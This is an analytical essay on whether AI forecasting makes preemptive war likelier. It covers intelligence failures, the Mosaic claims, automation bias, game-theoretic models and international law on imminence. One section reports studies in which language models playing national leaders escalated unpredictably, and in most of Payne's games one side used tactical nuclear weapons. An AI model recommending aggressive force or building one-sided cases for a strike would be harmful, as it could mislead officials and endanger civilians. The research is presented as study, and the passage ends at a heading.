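On 7 October 2023 Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza and killed about 1,200 people. The New York Times reported that Israeli intelligence had obtained a Hamas battle plan of about 40 pages more than a year earlier. In July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, warned that a Hamas exercise closely resembled the plan, but a colonel replied that the scenario was imaginary.

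A few hours before Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023, Israeli intelligence noticed that dozens of phones in Gaza had begun using Israeli SIM cards, which fighters might need once they crossed the border. Senior officials discussed this and other signs during the night, but thought an exercise or a small raid was more likely than an invasion. Hamas had activated such cards before without attacking. The army also believed that Hamas did not want a full-scale war, and it relied on a border fence equipped with sensors, cameras and remotely operated guns, some of which Hamas disabled with drones during the attack.

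Much like Petrov, the officials compared the signs with what they thought the enemy wanted and concluded that the signs were misleading. Petrov was right but the officials were wrong, so a general rule of trusting human judgement over equipment would be as bad as the opposite rule.

Software might have connected the battle plan, the exercise and the SIM cards more quickly than people did. But if its developers had trained it on earlier SIM card activations, it could have learned to treat new ones as harmless. A higher score also probably wouldn't have persuaded a colonel who had already read an analyst's explicit warning. The case also offers little support for preemptive force, because with a few hours' warning, Israel could have moved soldiers to the border and woken residents there without striking first.

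### The claim about Mosaic

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses a program called Mosaic, which contains software from Palantir. After Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, several commentators claimed that Mosaic had triggered the attack. They said that an algorithm had inferred from ambiguous data that Iran was seeking a bomb, that the agency's board had acted on the inference, and that this had given Israel its excuse.

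Parts of this are true. In 2018 the agency completed Mosaic, an overhaul of its inspection IT that cost about €41 million. Bloomberg reported that year that Palantir's software was central to the system and helped the agency analyse large amounts of data about Iran. Palantir had previously sold predictive software to police forces, which is probably where the idea of a machine predicting Iranian guilt came from.

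The rest lacks evidence. Nobody has published a Mosaic forecast of an Iranian attack, or shown that the program produces such forecasts. On 12 June, the governments on the IAEA's board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in breach of its obligations. The majority cited Iran's failure to explain nuclear material at undeclared sites. Inspectors had found traces of uranium in physical samples from several of these sites, and much of the activity dated from decades earlier.

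The timing does not fit either, because Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, said he had ordered preparations for the attack in November 2024 and had first planned it for April 2025. Days after the attack began, Rafael Grossi, the agency's director, said publicly that the agency had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a nuclear weapon. If Mosaic, the agency's own software, had predicted an imminent bomb, his statement would have contradicted it.

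Palantir's tools may have influenced which documents analysts read or which sites inspectors visited, and the agency has not disclosed enough to rule that out. But helping to organise an inspector's files is very different from triggering a war, and Israel had its own intelligence.

### When people defer to a machine

There are only a few historical cases, and people tend to record the dramatic ones, but experiments can vary one factor at a time. The main worry about human control of software is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

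In a study published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Some participants then received a suggestion from a human analyst and others from an AI system, with varying descriptions of how well tested the source was. Participants could then change their answers.

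People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little skill overestimate themselves. If the pattern holds for officials, a short introductory course on AI could make some of them trust the technology too much. But the study compared people with different levels of knowledge rather than training the same people over time, so it does not establish that a course would have this effect.

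Its participants were also ordinary citizens who identified aircraft at no risk to themselves. A defence minister deciding whether to bomb an airfield has advisers, more time than a radar operator and far more to lose. These differences might make the minister more cautious, but they could also make the minister more likely to defer to the machine, since a minister who ignores a warning and is then attacked will have to explain why. Lavender's reported 20-second checks suggest that work pressure can matter more than what people know about AI.

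### Language models in simulated crises

A government might ask a language model how likely an attack is and also how to respond to a warning. Researchers have studied this second use by having models play national leaders.

In an influential early experiment published in 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had eight fictional countries, all controlled by the same model, choose from a list of diplomatic and military actions over 14 turns. All five models they tested sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict, including in scenarios that began without a conflict. A few runs ended with the use of nuclear weapons. The worst results came from a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. Nobody would use those models for this purpose now, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

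Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with people, which Rivera's team had not done. They had 214 national security experts play a fictional crisis between the United States and China in teams, and then had language models simulate the same teams. The experts and the models broadly agreed, but they differed significantly on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. When a model simulated the discussion within a team, its players agreed with one another far too easily. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the outcome, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to predict a particular rival's behavior with such a simulation.

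Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, used a simpler design that makes the causes easier to see. He described a possible invasion to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and asked how strongly it favoured going ahead, on a scale from 0 to 100. He varied seven facts, each with two settings, for a total of 128 combinations. He ran each combination 100 times in each of five scenarios, collecting 64,000 answers.

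In the scenario he calls preemptive war, the model's average score was 32.7, and 18 percent of its answers were above 50. Strong domestic support and a high probability of victory each raised the score by about 24 points. International condemnation, deaths and economic damage each lowered it by much less, usually 5 to 10 points. Of these costs, civilian deaths had the smallest effect across all five scenarios. A window of opportunity that was about to close made a significant difference only in this scenario and one about a separatist island.

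However, his preemptive scenario closely resembles Iraq in 2003. The enemy "may be rebuilding weapons of mass destruction", and no attack is imminent, so this is a case of preventive force. None of the seven facts gives the probability that the enemy will attack, so the model had no forecast to act on. The experiment shows that the model would weigh the chance of winning heavily, but not whether it would favor force without evidence of an attack.

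The answers also depended on the model. Given the same questions, GPT-4o averaged 2.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 averaged 39.1. Claude Sonnet 3.5's support for invasion fell when victory was more likely, which Chupilkin calls paradoxical. A government that took advice from one of these models could have received a very different answer from another, although all of them are now long out of date.

Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, tested newer models in early 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of nuclear-armed states against each other in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which could differ. In 20 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. Full-scale nuclear war was rare, but no model surrendered or chose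 to accommodate its opponent.

The effect of deadlines is most relevant to imminence. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a fixed end, but became much more aggressive as a set deadline approached. Lawyers who favour the last window of opportunity test also give legal weight to a closing window. A government could therefore describe a crisis to its software as a last chance, receive a recommendation to strike, and treat it as independent support for that description.

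The 20 out of 21 result is not a forecast of what governments would do. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, despite many crises. Payne's games began in a crisis, offered nuclear weapons as moves and had a winner. The models had no cities to lose, no generals who might refuse an order and no allies to consult. Human players in a war game do not face real deaths either, and might also act more recklessly than they would in office. Without people playing the same 21 games, nobody can tell how much of the result comes from the models and how much from the rules.

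Simulations are better at comparing versions of the same situation. If a new deadline or a reworded threat changes a model's advice from waiting to striking, that fault is worth finding before a crisis. The obvious next experiment would give officials and models the same evidence about a rival and raise the stated probability of attack from 50 to 90 percent. In some runs the warning should be false, with evidence of the error available to anyone who asks, because Petrov's radar and the London officers' doubts were useful only to someone who checked.

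## Would better prediction make crises safer?

The people and AI models in these cases reacted to their own side's warnings. When two hostile states both have warning systems, each government also watches how the other responds to warnings, so one machine's mistake can alarm both. But governments have also started wars because they misjudged a rival, and better information should prevent some of those wars. Theorists have worked out fairly precisely when better prediction helps and when it does harm, though they have tested only parts of the theory.

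### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Schelling, an American economist, asked in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) whether two rational governments that both prefer peace could still frighten each other into war. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition), he imagined going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other may be thinking the same.

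A simple game between two states shows what the danger depends on. Each state decides whether to strike or wait, and the table gives the damage it suffers, on an arbitrary scale.

| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| State waits | 0 | 100 |
| State strikes | 60 | 60 |

Striking brings a loss of 60 because the rival hits back with its surviving weapons. If *q* is the probability that the rival will strike, waiting brings an average loss of 100*q*, so the state does better by striking once *q* exceeds 60 percent.

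Suppose new software finds more of the rival's mobile missiles. Fewer of them would survive a first strike, so the state's loss from striking first falls to 30. The probability of attack at which it would strike then falls to 30 percent. The state still prefers peace, in which it loses nothing, but it will now start a war on much weaker evidence.

Schelling found that the two governments' fears do not build on each other in this game if both governments are rational and know the same facts. Suppose each state has some known chance of attacking regardless of its interests, because its leaders are reckless or somebody makes a mistake. If that chance is below both thresholds, neither government strikes out of fear, and because both can work this out, they have nothing further to fear. If it is above one state's threshold, that state strikes, and the other, expecting this, tries to strike first.

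| Chance that each state attacks regardless | If striking costs 60 | If striking costs 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | Both wait | Both wait |
| 40 percent | Both wait | Both strike |
| 65 percent | Both strike | Both strike |

In the middle row, better targeting turns a tense peace into a war. This happens even if only one state has the new software, because its rival will expect the strike and so have a new reason to attack.

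Real governments never know exactly the same facts. Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, gave each side its own very accurate but private estimate of how much peace is worth. Neither side can be quite sure what the other's estimate is, so each has to allow for a small chance that the other will attack. For two equally armed states, they found that peace is then sustainable only if:

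(gain from attacking a peaceful rival) + (gain from attacking a rival that is also attacking) < 0

In the game above, attacking a peaceful rival changes a state's payoff by −60. Attacking a rival that is also attacking changes it by +40, because the state loses 60 instead of 100. These changes sum to −20, so peace survives. If a state that attacks loses only 30, the changes are −30 and +70, which sum to 40, and peace breaks down even though neither state would gain by attacking a peaceful rival. The sum becomes positive when the loss from attacking falls below 50.

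This holds even when each side's private information is almost perfect. So a very accurate forecast that only one government can see may do little to remove the fear of a first strike.

### Two warning systems watching each other

Schelling found that imperfect warning systems can make fear build up between rational governments. A government that grows more worried about being attacked will demand less evidence before it responds to an alarm. That makes it more likely to attack because of a false alarm, so its rival has good reason to worry more and demand less evidence too.

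Suppose states A and B each have a system that catches 95 percent of attacks but raises a false alarm in 16 percent of quiet months. An alarm is then about six times as likely when an attack is coming as when one is not. Suppose also that each government treats the arming of the other's bombers as equally strong evidence, and that each initially puts the chance of an attack at 10 percent. By Bayes' rule, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds of an attack by about six.

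| What happens | A's estimate that B will strike | B's estimate that A will strike |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10 percent | 10 percent |
| A's system raises a false alarm, and A arms its bombers | 40 percent | 10 percent |
| B detects this and arms its own bombers | 40 percent | 40 percent |
| A detects B's armed bombers | 80 percent | 40 percent |

A has now passed the 60 percent threshold and strikes, although B never planned to attack. With a threshold of 30 percent, A would have struck after the first false alarm.

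B's sensors correctly showed that A had armed its bombers, and A was more dangerous than before because its own estimate had risen. A's mistake was in the last row, where it counted B's alert as new evidence of a planned attack even though A's own alert had caused it. If B would have armed its bombers in response whether or not it planned to attack, A's estimate should have stayed near 40 percent. American analysts made a similar mistake when they counted one Iraqi source several times.

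But A cannot ignore B's alert, because B is now frightened as well. If B's threshold for striking were 30 percent, its estimate of 40 percent would lead it to strike, and A would be right to fear that. In November 1983 an American intelligence officer advised against answering a Soviet alert with an American one. That advice may have stopped a similar sequence early.

A more accurate system makes false alarms rarer but also makes each one more dangerous. If only 1 percent of quiet months produced a false alarm, A would have about one-sixteenth as many. But a single alarm would raise A's estimate from 10 to 91 percent, so A would strike without waiting to see what B did.

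Schelling concluded from this that two equally trustworthy states might both be safer with no warning systems at all. He also concluded that a rich state might benefit from paying to improve its enemy's system, since the enemy's false alarms endanger both states, and that a technical advance is not always stabilising, because the owner of a better system may choose a more sensitive setting and end up with more false alarms than before. The two governments could agree to use less sensitive settings, but neither could easily check that the other had kept the agreement. Checking would be at least as hard with software, since an operator can change an alert threshold in seconds.

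Mutual fear seems to have caused few wars on its own. In 1995 the political scientist Dan Reiter examined all the wars between states since 1816 and found only three that were preemptive: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War and the 1967 war between Israel and its neighbours. This is good evidence that frightened governments usually wait, but weaker evidence about a future in which software has reduced the drawbacks of striking first, or about nuclear crises, which have been too few to estimate reliably how often they lead to preemptive war.

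### Wars that better information could prevent

The opposing argument starts from the work of James Fearon, an American political scientist. He pointed out in 1995 that because war is expensive, two states should nearly always be able to find a peaceful settlement that both prefer to fighting. They sometimes fail to, he argued, partly because each has private information about its own strength or resolve.

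Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. State A has a 60 percent chance of winning and taking everything. On average, war would leave A with 50 and B with 30, so both would prefer any settlement that gave A between 50 and 70.

Now suppose B wrongly thinks A has only a 30 percent chance of winning. B expects 60 from a war, so it will let A have at most 40, while A will accept no less than 50. No settlement satisfies both, and they fight. They could have settled if B had estimated A's strength accurately.

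If state B underestimates state A's strength, A could try to correct the mistake by telling B how strong it is. But weak states also claim to be strong, so B has little reason to believe A. Proof may require A to reveal a weapon or a plan that works only if B does not know about it. Better intelligence can let B learn A's strength without A revealing it, particularly if both governments have such intelligence and know that the other does.

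The best statistical evidence that better prediction could make crises safer comes from spy satellites. *Spying from Space* (Early and Gartzke 2021) studied pairs of states from 1950 to 2010 and found that military disputes with many deaths were significantly less likely when either state had reconnaissance satellites, and especially when both did. In an article for the Lowy Institute, Early and Gartzke explain that attackers cannot count on surprise because they know satellites are watching. A state with satellites can also be more confident that no surprise attack is coming, so it has less need to preempt one.

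The satellite study accounted for military power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries, but states with satellites may differ from others in ways that are harder to measure. Satellite surveillance is also unusually open, because both governments can know that a satellite is passing over an airfield, and hiding the aircraft is difficult. A machine forecast is usually secret, so a rival does not know whether it stands at 5 percent or 90 percent. The study is therefore good evidence that mutual surveillance makes crises safer, but only weak evidence that secret forecasting does. Openness also doesn't stop an attacker who doesn't need surprise. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 even though its military buildup was closely watched.

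The effect of better prediction also depends on whether a government is aggressive out of fear or because it expects its opponent to give in. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, modelled two states that can each seize disputed land and risk a fight. If conflict would do little harm and moving first gives a large advantage, each state becomes more aggressive when it expects aggression. If conflict would do great harm, each state seizes land because it expects the other to give in. Publicly warning a state that "we know what you are planning, and we will resist" could therefore restrain one that expects its opponent to give in, but provoke one that fears aggression. However, they note that fear of a surprise attack could make states respond aggressively even if conflict would be harmful.

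### When power is about to shift

Accurate information does not make a crisis safer if one state expects to become much weaker and cannot trust its rival to be generous later. This is a commitment problem, and the American political scientist Robert Powell gave the standard account of it in 2006.

In the example of the disputed territory, suppose both governments correctly forecast that A's chance of winning will fall from 60 to 20 percent next year, and that 5 of the territory's value comes from this year and 95 from later. If A fights now, it can expect 50 (60 percent of 100, minus the cost of 10). If it waits, B can use its new strength next year to leave A with only 9, which is what A would expect from fighting then (20 percent of 95, minus the cost of 10). Even if B lets A have all of this year's value, A ends up with 14. B could promise to be generous, but it would have no reason to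 keep the promise once it was stronger.

Both sides have a perfect forecast in this example, and the forecast is A's reason for war. The war would be preventive, because B has no plan to attack.

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued in 2014 that many sudden shifts in power happen because a government chooses to arm, for instance by building nuclear weapons. If its rival could see this immediately and would respond with war, the government would usually choose not to arm, and neither would have to fight. But a government that might be able to arm secretly may try it, and a rival with poor information may attack a country that was not arming. They used the 2003 invasion of Iraq as an example of such a mistake.

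Better monitoring can therefore prevent a preventive war if the shift in power depends on something the rising state can choose not to do. It helps much less if the shift comes from population or economic growth, which a government is unlikely to give up. The argument also assumes that a rising state that does not arm can trust its rival not to attack. If it expects an attack anyway, it has good reason to arm as fast as it can.

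### Responding to a warning without attacking

In the game, a government that receives a warning can only strike or wait. Real governments often have options in between, and having them may matter more than the accuracy of the forecast.

Suppose a surprise attack would cause a state a loss of 100, and dispersing its aircraft to other bases would reduce that loss to 40 but cause a loss of 2 whether or not the attack comes. Dispersal is worthwhile once the chance of attack exceeds about 3 percent, because it saves 60 if the attack comes. After dispersal, the expected loss from waiting is at most 40 even if the attack is certain, so a strike that causes the state a loss of 60 is never the better choice. If better targeting has reduced the loss from striking to 30, striking is the better choice after dispersal only when the chance of attack exceeds 75 percent, compared with 30 percent without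 dispersal.

A fairly poor forecast is enough to justify a precaution as minor as dispersal, provided it comes in time. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) counts an alert that arrives too late to be useful as a failure, like an attack that came with no alert. Setting the system to warn earlier will usually produce more false alarms, but a false alarm that leads to dispersal causes a loss of 2 rather than a war.

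However, dispersal can look like preparation for an attack. Submarines leaving port in a hurry were on the KGB's list of signs of war, although a submarine at sea is also much safer from a surprise strike. Moving aircraft away from the border should cause less alarm than loading them with bombs.

Forces that can survive a surprise attack without moving are better still, because their owner does not have to react to a warning. Schelling thought a state should want its enemy's retaliatory forces to be safe as well as its own, since an enemy who fears losing them may strike first. For this reason, he considered missile submarines reassuring if nobody could find them. His arithmetic for land-based missiles also shows the possible effect of better targeting. In his example, the defender needs 100 surviving missiles, and each attacking missile has a 50 percent chance of destroying its target. The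 table's last column adds the result for a 90 percent chance.

| Defender's missiles | Attacking missiles needed at 50 percent | Attacking missiles needed at 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | about 200 | about 110 |
| 400 | about 800 | about 330 |
| 800 | about 2,400 | about 780 |

If each missile has a 50 percent chance of destroying its target, an attacker needs 2,400 missiles against a defender who has 800. At 90 percent, it needs slightly fewer than 800. The calculation assumes that the attacker fires everything at once and knows where every target is. Software that finds hidden launchers would help most with the second condition.

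A peaceful state is also safer if it knows that its rival's system would correctly classify it as peaceful. Suppose state A's forecasts are excellent, but state B, which is peaceful, believes they are unreliable. B still has to fear that A will attack by mistake. A could prove the forecasts are accurate by showing B how the system works, but B might then learn how to fool it. Satellites largely avoid this problem because an army is hard to hide even when a government knows that satellites are watching.

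In the airfield case, the rival may be planning to disperse its aircraft because it fears the strike that the government is considering. Once its aircraft are safe, the rival has less reason to attack first, so the week that looks like the government's last chance to strike could also be the most dangerous of the crisis. If the rival has already decided to invade, however, dispersal will not make it less likely to do so.

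### AI and nuclear weapons

The consequences of striking first matter most between nuclear powers, which have mostly avoided war because each could retaliate after an attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), describe three ways AI could weaken this protection. Autonomous weapons could quickly attack nuclear forces and the systems that command them, AI-based intelligence could find warheads, missiles and submarines, and AI advice to military leaders could make major wars more likely.

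Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, accept that machine learning could help locate mobile missiles and submarines, but point out that an attacker would have to track them long enough to hit them. To disarm its opponent, the attacker would also have to find nearly all of them at about the same time. Fearon has since argued that countermeasures could defeat a disarming strike even if the attacker had superhuman AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that fear of a first strike could make governments quick to fire in a crisis even if the fear were unjustified.

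Horowitz and colleagues expect the governments most afraid of losing their ability to retaliate to accept the riskiest kinds of automation. These governments also have the most reason to react quickly to a warning. But Horowitz and colleagues think automation could make a crisis safer if it gave leaders more time, for example by processing early-warning data faster. The extra time makes a crisis safer only if leaders use it to check the warning, and makes it more dangerous if they use it to launch sooner.

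A government might automate its nuclear weapons to make its threats more believable. A rival may doubt that a president would start a nuclear war over a small country, but a computer will do what it is programmed to do. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. If its sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and it had lost contact with the leadership, it would pass the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer in a bunker. Because Perimeter responded to explosions rather than forecasts, it arguably reduced the pressure on Soviet leaders to launch on an uncertain warning.

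*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested whether automation makes threats more believable. British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public imagined a Russian invasion of Estonia and read different versions of a Russian threat against countries that helped Estonia. Participants found explicit nuclear threats more credible than vague ones and were more willing to give in to them. All three studies also gave some evidence that an automated threat was more credible or more effective than one under human control, though the results were somewhat inconsistent.

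Members of the public thought automation made accidental nuclear use more likely, but the members of Parliament did not. If other officials agree with the members of Parliament, they may underestimate the main danger of such a system. The experiments suggest that governments could have a reason to automate threats. They do not test whether automation makes war more likely, because none of the participants received a warning or had to decide whether to strike.

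War games can show how AI models behave if they believe that striking first is safer, but not whether AI has made it safer. In one scenario from the nuclear games reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne told the models that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated would face annihilation.

### Preventive war against a rival's AI programme

Some recent papers discuss whether a state might attack a rival's AI programme to stop it from becoming too powerful. Such an attack would be preventive, because it would be based on a forecast of the rival's future power rather than of an attack by the rival.

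*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, suggests that leaders might attack preventively if they feared that a rival was about to gain overwhelming power through AI far more capable than people. It notes that the philosopher Bertrand Russell once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, which shows that governments can be tempted to strike first and still decide against it.

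*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that a state racing to build such AI runs a serious risk of war between great powers unless its rivals do not understand what is at stake, do not know about the project or think they can win the race themselves.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure that war would follow. Leaders may dismiss the forecast as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop the programme, and the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. But they think the risk would grow if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly. They note that AI capabilities are much harder to count than planes or missiles. By Debs and Monteiro's reasoning, this makes a mistaken attack more likely, because a government would struggle to tell a dangerous programme from an ordinary one.

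*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers whether the United States could reassure its rivals by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The paper acknowledges that this is very difficult if everyone is certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power, because a promise made now may mean little once the country is strong enough to ignore it, and its leaders or their aims could change.

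However, they think reassurance becomes easier if rivals doubt that such power is possible, that the United States will get it, or that Washington would use it against them. A modest increase in trust might then be enough to keep rivals from attacking. A better forecast could remove that doubt, and if it showed that overwhelming American power was coming, it would strengthen the rivals' motive for war.

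## Does a machine forecast change the legal test?

As forecasts improve, governments may gain both the means and the motive to strike earlier. Lawyers have only recently begun to ask whether governments would also gain the legal right to do so. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, expect that AI will soon contribute more directly to decisions to go to war, and cite reports that developers have already tested systems that predict aggression.

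### A proposal to let machines strike early

In *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*, Grimal and Pollard (2022) make the boldest proposal, which is to let an advanced AI system lawfully authorise force against a grave threat that is not imminent. They call such force pre-emptive, but it is preventive in the terms used here, and they accept that the law does not generally permit it now.

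Necessity makes force a last resort. A state that expects an attack in 2029 and wants to strike in 2021 has eight years to try other things, so it can hardly claim to have run out of options. Grimal and Pollard would therefore test necessity as of 2029. If the machine has worked through every move and found that in 2029 force will be the only way to stop the attack, the state could treat the requirement as met in 2021. The machine would also have to compare the harm from acting sooner with the harm from acting later, including the aftermath of the war.

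They compare this to a chess engine, which looks ahead from the opening to the endgame. They mention that Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion, called one move by a chess app pointless, and they treat people's inability to understand some machine moves as a reason to trust the machine. That is sensible in chess, where anyone can play out thousands of games and count the wins, but nobody can do this with wars. Even chess engines search only some lines and estimate the rest.

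Roscini answers that chess has two players and a limited set of moves, while a real crisis has an unlimited number of variables. He argues that AI can set out possible futures but cannot identify with enough certainty which one will happen.

Better prediction would also leave one problem with the proposal unsolved. To establish that force will be the only option in 2029, a forecast has to establish that everything the state could try before then will fail. If it does, the state can already show that it has no alternative and does not need a new test. Otherwise, the new test excuses the state from trying those alternatives. Grimal and Pollard expect these systems to be able to manipulate events as well as predict them, and a system that could do this would have a good chance of preventing the attack without force.

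They also argue that states already act against distant threats by using propaganda to weaken their rivals. They call this "self-defense by proxy" and think it shows that some pre-emptive self-defence may already be lawful. But most propaganda is not a use of force, so a state does not need a right of self-defence to spread it, and other governments' tolerance of it is a poor precedent for pre-emptive force.

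### Does it matter whether a machine made the forecast?

Katie Johnston takes almost the opposite position in an article on the armed attack threshold in International Law Studies' *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (2026). She argues that the rules on resorting to force do not depend on how or why anyone decided to use it. Because the definition of an armed attack does not mention fault or intention, in her view it makes no difference whether a person or a machine started the attack, or whether either was mistaken, and the use of AI does not in itself make an attack more or less grave. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) similarly finds that Australia, Estonia, France and the United States judge cyber operations mainly by their consequences.

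Suppose the government in the airfield case bombs its rival because of a wrong forecast. On Johnston's reasoning, the bombing is still an armed attack, so the rival, which had planned no attack, could lawfully fight back.

Leys (2020), in *AWS, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, is less sure that this holds for autonomous weapons that fire without an order. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice treated sending armed bands across a border as a possible armed attack, but not supplying weapons to such bands. If courts treat an autonomous weapon like a supplied weapon rather than an armed band, a state it hits might have no right of self-defence. Leys suggests that a court could avoid this result by looking only at the damage, or by treating small attacks by machines as border incidents, which make a state liable but do not entitle the victim to go to war.

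Deeks and colleagues would limit automatic cyber responses to the least force that stops the attack, until a person can assess the situation. None of this applies to a decision-support system, because an official orders the strike and the state is plainly responsible for it.

Johnston's argument is convincing for attacks that have happened. She accepts that AI requires lawyers to consider what "imminence" means, but her argument helps less with that question. An attack that has not happened has no effects to measure, so a government can only weigh the evidence that it is coming. Lawyers can insist that this evidence be good without caring whether a person or a program produced it. On this view, a machine forecast, like a satellite photograph, can change the outcome of a particular case without changing the test.

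### Time, certainty and alternatives

In practice a forecast could push governments towards a looser or a stricter reading of each part of the test.

| Requirement | How a forecast could loosen it | How a forecast could tighten it |
|---|---|---|
| Time: the attack is about to happen | Officials call an attack imminent because a system predicts it for next month | The same forecast shows that an attack this week is unlikely |
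| Certainty: the attack is coming | A probability replaces evidence that the rival has decided to attack | A recorded estimate of 5 percent contradicts officials who called the attack certain |
| Alternatives: nothing else would stop it | A prediction that talks will fail brings the "last chance" forward | A simulation turns up an option that officials had missed |

Iruobe and Uhumuavbi (2026), in *Retaliatory sovereignty*, argue that the imminence requirement is already loosening because states claiming self-defence increasingly rely on predictive risk assessments and algorithms that identify threats. In their view, this stretches Article 51 both in time and in the evidence it requires, and makes imminence a "flexible and technologically mediated category". Their main case is Israel and Iran. Official arguments about Iran did use a flexible idea of imminence, but neither Israel nor the United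 States cited a machine forecast as a legal justification.

Roscini adds that forecasts could extend self-defence beyond the end of an attack. American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate the chance that a defendant will reoffend, and a similar system could estimate whether a state will attack again. A government could then cite the predicted attack to justify a response that would otherwise come too late. But researchers can check COMPAS against the later records of thousands of defendants, and no such record exists for states.

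Certainty raises a different problem, because expressing it as a number can lead lawyers to set a cutoff. Many machine learning systems are partly random, as Roscini notes, so the same data can produce different outputs. Suppose lawyers settled on 90 percent, and a system gave 92 percent on one run and 87 percent on the next. The legality of a war would depend on which figure the minister saw, and an official who wanted a war could keep running the program until it produced a figure of at least 90 percent.

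Errors can also build up when one program feeds another. Deeks and colleagues warn that a small bias in the first recommendation can distort the second and third. A government might use one program to predict the attack, another to predict whether talks will fail and a third to predict whether the strike will work. If each gives 80 percent when the true figure is 70, and the three questions are independent, officials would calculate a 51 percent chance that all three conclusions are right, when the true chance is 34 percent.

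The second program would be particularly hard to trust. If its developers trained it mainly on crises that ended in war, its data would include few successful talks, and it would tend to predict that talks will fail.

Legal disagreements can also affect how the software is trained. Deeks and colleagues point out that a state with a permissive view of self-defence would train its system on different historical examples than a cautious state would. If developers label Israel's 1981 bombing of the Osirak reactor, which the Security Council unanimously condemned, as a lawful response to an imminent attack, the system will learn to find imminence in similar cases. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, argues more generally that developers build legal interpretations and value judgements into military software long before any war. An official using the system may not know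 that a contractor chose its definition of "imminent" years earlier.

Roscini's doubt about turning legal ideas into code applies more to older software, which follows fixed rules, than to today's language models. These models can write a competent legal argument about necessity without anyone having coded the concept. But they can write one for either side, so a government that asks for the case for striking will probably get a good argument for it.

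Forecasts could tighten the test most by showing that there is still time before an attack. Officials whose own forecast put the chance of an attack tomorrow at 3 percent would have to explain why they did not use the remaining time, or why waiting would have deprived them of their only defence. Because a state has to use the information available to it, a government with good software may have to meet a higher standard than a poor neighbour without any. Some governments might choose not to run the program if they expect an unwelcome result, but they would then be ignoring information they could easily have had.

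### The expected-harm rule

Some American scholars would judge a strike mainly by comparing expected costs. John Yoo, who had worked in the Justice Department office that wrote the October 2002 opinion on Iraq, argued in 2004 that the case for force should depend on how probable an attack is and how much harm it would do. Eric Posner and Alan Sykes made a related economic argument in 2005. In its simplest form, the rule allows a state to strike if:

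(probability of attack) × (harm from the attack) > (harm from striking)

A machine forecast fits this rule well because it supplies the first term, the probability of attack. Suppose that a strike would kill 20,000 people and would be sure to prevent an attack that would otherwise kill 1,000,000. Under the rule, the state should strike whenever the probability of attack exceeds 2 percent. In the earlier example of a fairly accurate warning system, an alarm between two hostile states meant about a 9 percent chance of attack. The rule would therefore justify a strike after such an alarm, even though about ten in eleven of these alarms are false.

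If the figures are right, a government that follows the rule saves lives overall, because eleven strikes after eleven alarms would kill 220,000 people and prevent one attack that would have killed 1,000,000. There are several reasons to doubt the figures.

One objection is that the rule would make war much more frequent. In the example, attacks come about once in 83 years, but alarms come about once in seven and a half. A government that struck after each alarm would therefore bomb its neighbour about every seven and a half years, nearly always by mistake. The calculation also assumes that the neighbour would be no more likely to attack after being bombed, which is very hard to believe.

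The neighbour may also follow the same rule. In a serious crisis, each government could easily put the chance of an attack above 2 percent, and each would know that the other was ready to strike at that level. Schelling described this reciprocal fear, and a 2 percent threshold is so low that almost any crisis would set it off.

The government that wants to strike also supplies the figures. If 1,000 of the 20,000 people the strike would kill are its own citizens and it counts only them, the threshold falls from 2 percent to 0.1 percent, which in the example is the average monthly risk before anyone checks for an alarm. Exaggerating the harm from the attack also lowers the threshold. With so few attacks to learn from, forecasters find it very hard to tell a 1 percent risk from a 3 percent risk, and in this example the decision to go to war depends on the difference.

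### What a day's delay is worth

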